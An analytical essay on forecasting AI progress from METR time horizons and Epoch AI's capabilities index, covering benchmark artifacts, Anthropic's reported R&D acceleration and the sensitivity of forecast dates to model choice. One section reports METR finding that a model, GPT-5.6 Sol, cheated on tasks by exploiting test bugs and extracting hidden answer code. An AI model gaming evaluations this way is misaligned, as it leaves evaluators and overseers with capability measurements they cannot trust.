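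The mathematics cannot fully explain METR's data, because the horizons rose sharply before o1. The table uses the horizons from Epoch AI's first analysis, which are based on METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | Release date | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 5.4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (first version) | 6 November 2023 | 126.0 | 8.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | 18.7 minutes |
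| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 22.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 | 29.6 minutes |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 39.2 minutes |

On the ECI, o1-preview is nearly 6 points ahead of the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On METR's measure, the large jump came with the June version, which more than doubled the previous best time horizon. o1-preview's horizon was only 19% longer, and a non-reasoning model overtook it six weeks later. The horizons have wide intervals (9 to 34 minutes for the June Sonnet and 12 to 41 for o1-preview), so their order is uncertain. Still, someone using only this table would probably date the change to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

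One possible reason is that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without teaching it to write out long chains of reasoning. In that case, the important change was training on problems with checkable answers, and long visible reasoning came later as a result. The only evidence for this is that the model was unusually good at software work for its time. Reinforcement learning from human preferences arrived too early to explain a change in 2024, since OpenAI had applied it to InstructGPT by January 2022.

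Better training data could also have contributed. Developers may have cleaned their text more carefully and included more code, which would help most on the software tasks that METR uses. But these changes would be expected to improve models gradually over several years, so they don't explain why progress would speed up in 2024.

Epoch AI says that "reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that happened within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out intermediate steps, and companies used more computation for each answer. The trend data cannot separate the effects of these changes, so o1 is a reasonable marker for the group but weak evidence that any one of them caused the acceleration.

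### Did the tests change instead?

The three measures that show an acceleration all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may therefore have sped up on tasks with checkable answers, and less or not at all on others.

Lewis argues that the bend in the trend could come from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. In the ECI's statistical model, these newer benchmarks separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If the mix of tests shifts toward tasks that reasoning models do well, their scores will rise faster even if their general ability doesn't.

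METR's tasks could produce the same effect. The easiest quarter of the suite consists mainly of single short actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. If a project requires ten actions in a row, each with the same chance of success, raising that chance from 90% to 95% lifts the score on single actions by 5 percentage points and the score on projects from 35% to 60%. A steady improvement would look like a sudden acceleration when the best models moved from one group of tasks to the other. Lewis finds that scores begin to rise faster at about that point.

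This theory also accounts for WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with no join between old and new tests. It means the ECI and METR's horizon may not be independent evidence, since both could contain the same distortion. Lewis calls the case for the theory far from conclusive, and the timing is as much a problem for it as for the rival explanation. Developers made harder tests because models had become better at reasoning, so the new benchmarks and the new models would have arrived together whichever explanation is right.

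However, the acceleration after October 2024 may have been larger than METR's chart shows. The best time horizons rose from about 5 minutes to 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, but according to Nguyen and Fithian, tasks hardly get harder for an AI over that range. If they are right, the chart overstates progress in that earlier period.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, METR's first sign of faster growth since 2024 rested on six models. The faster growth remained after METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. This makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the join between short and long tasks affects the measured trend.

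### A second break in 2026?

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview revived the argument in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the model might mark a faster pace, especially on multi-step tasks that use tools. But he pointed out that it was a single model and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating.

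Epoch AI's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, but it can show whether the public record sped up. A line through the record-setters up to GPT-5, in August 2025, rises 14.1 points a year. A line through the seven record-setters since October 2025 rises 18.3 points a year, or 1.3 times as fast. But those seven models cover only eight months, and the last came out in June. Extending the period to 1 September 2026, with no new record, lowers the rate since October to 13.5 points a year, which eliminates the speed-up.

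The picture is similar for Anthropic alone, except that one model matters even more. In the same table, Anthropic's best score rose 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The next rate depends on where the count stops:

| Period after Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| To Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
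| To Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| To 1 September 2026, with Fable 5 still Anthropic's best | 16.9 | 1.3 times |

A difference of twelve days and one model changes the estimated speed-up from modest to large. Anthropic also measures the slope, using its own version of the ECI, and can include models that outsiders have never seen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and that its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, some weeks later, put it at about 1.7 times.

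METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to the findings that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

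The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 results directly from the choice of models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes it to METR's inclusion of models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says their training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues that these models decide the question. The public models alone are still consistent with Mythos being a single step on an otherwise unchanged trend, but the internal models continue at the faster pace.

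That is better evidence of a lasting change than any single release. It also makes dating harder, because an unreleased model has no release date. If the newest points on a chart are dated by the end of training and the older ones by release, the line will bend upward at the end even if progress is steady.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also says the estimate could be too low if automation speeds up research further.

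METR is confident that training compute did not grow any faster than before, which counts against Todd's suggestion for the year as a whole, though not necessarily for Mythos. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, with wide uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because faster individual work does not translate directly into faster progress for a company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

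The choice of baseline now affects whether Anthropic is judged to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR used the rate of 2024 and 2025 as its baseline. If the fastest sustained rate was higher than that, the same data would fall short of the threshold.

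Anthropic's answer depends on which models it counts. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that the model does not meet the threshold, although the assessment is uncertain. A day later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the two statements are consistent, because the second is based on the models Anthropic expects to build and on its overall rate of progress.

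## How the choice of systems moves forecasts

Extending a trend line into the future magnifies any error in its slope. OpenAI's 2018 compute trend fitted its 15 systems well, but it overestimated GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 100 or more, according to estimates at the time. Many forecasts of AI capability now extend METR's chart of 50% time horizons, so their dates depend on which models METR measures, which of those are included in the fit, and which model the forecaster starts from.

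### The models on METR's chart

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 frontier models and 4 near-frontier ones released from 2019 to 2025. The series runs from GPT-2, which had a time horizon of 2 seconds, through GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which reached 110 minutes. When METR (2026) re-measured its models on a larger set of tasks in January, it left some out, partly because they were far from the frontier at release and so unlikely to change the trend. Leaving them out makes sense for tracking the best available AI, but the resulting trend can't show how fast ordinary models improve.

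Two of the oldest points on the trend line show scores from substitute models. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the team tested later models that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and plotted their scores at the originals' release dates. If a substitute was better than its original, the early end of the line is too high and progress looks slower than it was.

Over the six years, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling the tasks and runs but not the models, so it excludes uncertainty from the choice of models. Further tests, including one that resampled the models, showed that the doubling time was unlikely to be much longer than eight months. When the team excluded tasks shorter than a minute and fitted only models from 2023 onward, the trend was about 20% faster but broadly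 agreed with the six-year trend, so the result did not depend on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Kwa and colleagues first published their paper a month before o3 came out. An early version gave a doubling time of 212 days, which *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) quotes, and the version that includes o3 gives 207 days. o3 lies well above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006), but a single model has limited influence on a six-year series. It has far more influence on a trend that covers only 2024 and 2025, for which Kwa and colleagues had seven frontier models.

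### Three starting dates, three forecasts

METR's January update gives a separate doubling time for each of three starting dates. To see how much the starting date matters, take Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 and which has a horizon of about 12 hours. On an exponential trend, the date at which models reach a longer horizon is

date = release date + doubling time × log2(target / starting horizon)

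Kwa and colleagues used a working month of 167 hours as their target, partly because new employees often begin to produce economic value after about a month. Starting from 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings (log2(167/12)) to reach this target and 7.4 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | February 2028 | January 2030 |
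| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The forecasts for a working month are 13 months apart, and those for a working year are 26 months apart.

These dates are only illustrative, because METR later corrected its method. In March, METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January doubling times do not. The correction probably has little effect on the slope. A 20% fall is a third of a doubling, and the trend since 2024 covers six or seven doublings, so lowering only its newest end by that much would lengthen the doubling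 time by around 5%.

Changing the tasks had a larger effect than that. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would put the working month in October 2027 instead of June. On the new set, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Both changes make the trend line steeper. The two fits also use slightly different sets of AI models, because METR re-measured only 14 of its 33. None of the 14 dates from before 2023, so the trend since 2019 combines old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new measurements of later models.

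Results from 2025 offer a rough test of which starting date gives better forecasts. In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days would have predicted growth of 2.5 times, and their doubling time of 143 days, based on models from 2024, would have predicted 3.8 times. The shorter window did better, but both predictions were too low. The test compares only a few models whose horizon estimates have wide intervals, and a short window would do equally badly if progress slowed.

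Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a working month was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the paper's conclusion (the introduction extends a similar range to mid-2031). The first row of the table has nearly the same doubling time but gives February 2028, mainly because the table starts from Opus 4.6, while the paper extends its fitted line. At 207 days per doubling, a line that reaches a working month in mid-2029 is at about 2.6 hours in February 2026, less than a quarter of Opus 4.6's horizon. The table assumes that later models will keep this lead, which would disappear if progress returned to the paper's line.

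### Which model the forecast starts from

The next table repeats the calculation for a working month with different starting points. Understanding AI gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

| Starting point | Horizon | Doubling every 88.6 days | Doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
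| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 h 53 min | February 2027 | August 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard method | 12 h | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | March 2027 | July 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, bottom of interval | 5 h | April 2027 | October 2028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, top of interval | 66 h | June 2026 | October 2026 |

Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast by one doubling time, so an error in the starting horizon matters fairly little if progress is fast. Apart from the last row, whose dates have already passed, the dates on the faster trend fall within four months of each other, while those on the slower trend span nine months.

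METR calculated the private-task figure because about 15% of its tasks are public, and a developer might have trained on them. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Almost all of that difference comes from RE-Bench, a small set of machine learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. On one of these problems, success rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

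The fitted curve can also give a system a shorter horizon for doing better. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve would drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter task length. METR tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

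The required reliability matters more than most of these choices. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* estimates that AI reaches 80% reliability on a task about 14 months after it reaches 50%, or two doublings at METR's original rate. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6, because its 80% horizon is only a little over an hour. An 80% horizon of one working month is about 7.2 doublings beyond that. If 80% horizons keep growing at the same rate as 50% horizons, AI would reach it in November 2027 on the fast trend and at the end of 2029 on the slow one.

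All of these forecasts also extend beyond METR's tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. In its January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the rest. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising with task length as it has so far. Somewhere between 30 and 167 hours, difficulty could level off, as they found it did between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise unusually steeply. Settling this requires longer tasks, whichever models a forecaster chooses.

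### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's horizon in three ways, and the last column of the table applies the 88.6-day doubling time to each result.

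| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | June 2027 |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | October 2026 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already reached |

None of the three ways of scoring cheating attempts is clearly right, and METR did not consider any of the resulting figures robust. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for something other than the skill being tested. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

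The treatment of cheating also affects whether Sol is included in the trend. At 11.3 hours, Sol's horizon is just short of Opus 4.6's and sets no record. At 71 or 270 hours, it would set a record, but some fits would then exclude Sol because its horizon is too long. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trends to horizons of a working month and a working year and follows METR's rule of omitting models with horizons above 16 hours. A fit that applied this rule and used only record-setting models would leave Sol out under all three estimates.

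Leaving out estimates above 16 hours can bias the slope. Suppose several new models have true horizons of around 16 hours, and noise moves half the estimates above that limit and half below. The rule removes only the high estimates, so the trend line ends too low and the forecast date is too late. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples its models 10,000 times to show how much its dates vary, but resampling can't restore models that the rule has already removed.

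METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess one doubtful measurement, but a forecaster who uses the trend to decide which of Sol's scores to believe cannot then count the chosen score as independent evidence for the trend.

METR has limited staff and warns on its tracking page that it may skip some releases entirely. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and covers public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

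The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the trend on software tasks, but they weaken the case for reading a one-month horizon as the ability to do any month-long job.

### Aschenbrenner's step from GPT-2 to GPT-4

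Some forecasts measure progress by the gap between two famous systems instead of fitting a line. The best known is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and argued that another step of the same size was likely by 2027. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by then.

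Aschenbrenner divided the first step into three ingredients. Training compute and the efficiency of algorithms had each been growing by about 3.2 times a year, or half an order of magnitude. The third, which he called "unhobbling", covered changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason at length. If all three continued for another four years, he expected ability to increase by about as much as before.

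His assumption about compute was reasonable for the largest training runs. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 24 times as much compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, which is growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. But as of September 2025, most of the best models had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, whereas his rate implied about 18 times. Growth in compute was not the main reason the best models improved.

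His assumption about algorithms is difficult to test because published estimates of efficiency growth range from a factor of 1.6 to about 60 per year, depending on the baseline. The third ingredient of his forecast, unhobbling, has held up best. Reasoning models arrived three months after the essay, and they fit his description of a change that gets much more out of a given pretrained model. However, forecasters cannot extrapolate unhobbling as they can compute, because each such change is a separate invention and he could not know how many more there would be.

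Unlike comparisons of models to children of different ages, METR's time-horizon series can be used to check whether a second advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 has happened. On the new tasks, the horizon grew about 105-fold in 49 months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4, doubling every 7.3 months. Another 105-fold increase would bring it to about six hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed it in February 2026, more than a year earlier than growth at the same rate would have reached it.

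By this measure, Aschenbrenner predicted the size of the step correctly but dated it slightly too late. His choice of models had little effect on the rate, since the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gives a doubling time of 6.5 months, close to 7.3 months.

His prediction of what a model could do after the second step was less well supported. In June 2026, METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, and in November its staff found no use for the evaluations that AI models had designed. However, METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Even if forecasters use a trend to correctly predict a hundredfold longer horizon, they need a separate argument to establish which jobs that horizon is long enough for.

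### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over most AI research within a few years. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that the group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's forecast dates have moved by several years in both directions.

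In December 2025, the project published a new model that pushed its dates back by about four years. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article in the Japanese technology press, gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an automated coder, which can develop software almost on its own, and July 2034 for superintelligence. According to Isshiki, the earlier model relied heavily on AI improving itself through software, while the new one gives more weight to limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

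Less than a year later, the dates had moved forward again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes an update that the AI Futures Project published after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says the project disagrees with him. The previous December, the project's central date for a less demanding milestone had been 2031.

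A forecast based on time horizons depends on a doubling time and a judgement about how long a horizon an AI would need to do the job. Raising the required horizon from a working month to a working year adds 3.6 doublings, which take 10 months at the fast pace and 23 months at the slow one. In the earlier table, changing both assumptions moves the forecast from January 2027 to January 2030, with the same starting model.

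The requirement also depends on whose working time is used to measure tasks. METR's task lengths mostly reflect the time newcomers to a project would take. On a few repairs to METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If that ratio applied generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an experienced employee's time. A month of that employee's work would then be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings further away, a delay of 7 to 12 months on the fast trend or 15 to 27 months on the slow one.

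Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should have moved toward earlier dates but criticises people for waiting until METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. He asks, "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?" (The AECI is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.) This is a good question because METR's estimate of the speed-up depended partly on unreleased models. But outsiders had little reason to rely on a company's claims about its own speed before METR had examined the company's data. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

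Witkin rejects such forecasts because METR's tasks are unrealistic and the people it timed are a small, biased sample. The tasks have automatic scoring and involve no other agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. These objections apply more to the level of the horizon than to its growth rate. If METR overstated every horizon by the same factor, the forecast would shift by a fixed number of doublings, but the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be misleading if AI were improving faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. Kwa and colleagues looked for this in their data and found similar trends for both, but their messier tasks still had automatic scoring.

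*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) argues from company data that real work does lag behind. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of the research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. He reports a similar gap at Google. This is more direct evidence about real work than any benchmark, but it covers only four months, and Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, has not published equally detailed data.

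### Was reasoning training a one-time gain?

A forecast that extends the fast trend since 2024 depends on the cause of that trend continuing. Toby Ord found that reinforcement learning needs far more extra compute than longer thinking does for the same gain, which is a reason to doubt that it can continue. If the early increases in reinforcement learning compute were cheap only because developers started from almost nothing, the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 includes a gain they can't repeat, and future progress should be slower.

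If horizons double every 88.6 days until the end of 2026, they will grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 157 hours. If they then return to the pace between GPT-2 and GPT-4, one doubling every 222 days, they will reach a working month early in 2027, almost exactly when they would have without the slowdown. But they will reach a working year in March 2029 instead of November 2027. Whether the speedup is temporary therefore affects forecasts for distant targets much more than for near ones.

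Ord expects longer reasoning to raise the cost of using AI. METR's chart would not show this increase because it plots how long a task takes humans, not how much the AI's attempt costs. Time horizons could keep rising at the same rate even as the longest tasks became too expensive to give to an AI.

The main reply to Ord is that the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Anthropic's index was rising faster than before, and METR's newest tests still show exponential gains on tasks with checkable answers. Ord's estimate of what reinforcement learning costs could still be right, because METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing part of the research. The disagreement is about whether such help can keep offsetting the rising cost of training. Mowshowitz says METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible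 bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

### Could the trend be the start of an S-curve?

Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. In the simplest S-curve, the horizon h grows at a rate that falls as it approaches a ceiling K:

growth rate = r × (1 − h/K)

At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time is only 11% longer than at the start. It is 33% longer at a quarter of the ceiling and twice as long at half. If the ceiling were 120 hours, no model would ever reach a working month, but Opus 4.6 would be at only a tenth of the ceiling, and the doubling time would have risen from 88.6 days to about 98. METR could not detect such a small change, because its interval for that model alone runs from 5 hours to 66.

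A good fit to an S-curve is weak evidence that progress is about to level off, because ceilings of 120 hours and 10,000 hours would both fit the data up to Opus 4.6 about equally well. A forecaster needs some independent reason, such as the cost of training, to prefer one ceiling to the other. None of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared in April 2026 has a ceiling, so that comparison does not help with the choice.

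Kwa and colleagues point out that the true trend could also be faster than exponential. An AI that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AI ever gets that far, growth must at some point outpace the curve. They expected automated AI research and the training of models as agents to speed up the trend, and limits on compute to slow it.

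The 16-hour rule could produce a plateau in the published horizons even if models were still improving as fast as before. Once the best models can do most of METR's tasks, only models that scored below 16 hours stay in the fit, so the points would level off near 16 hours.
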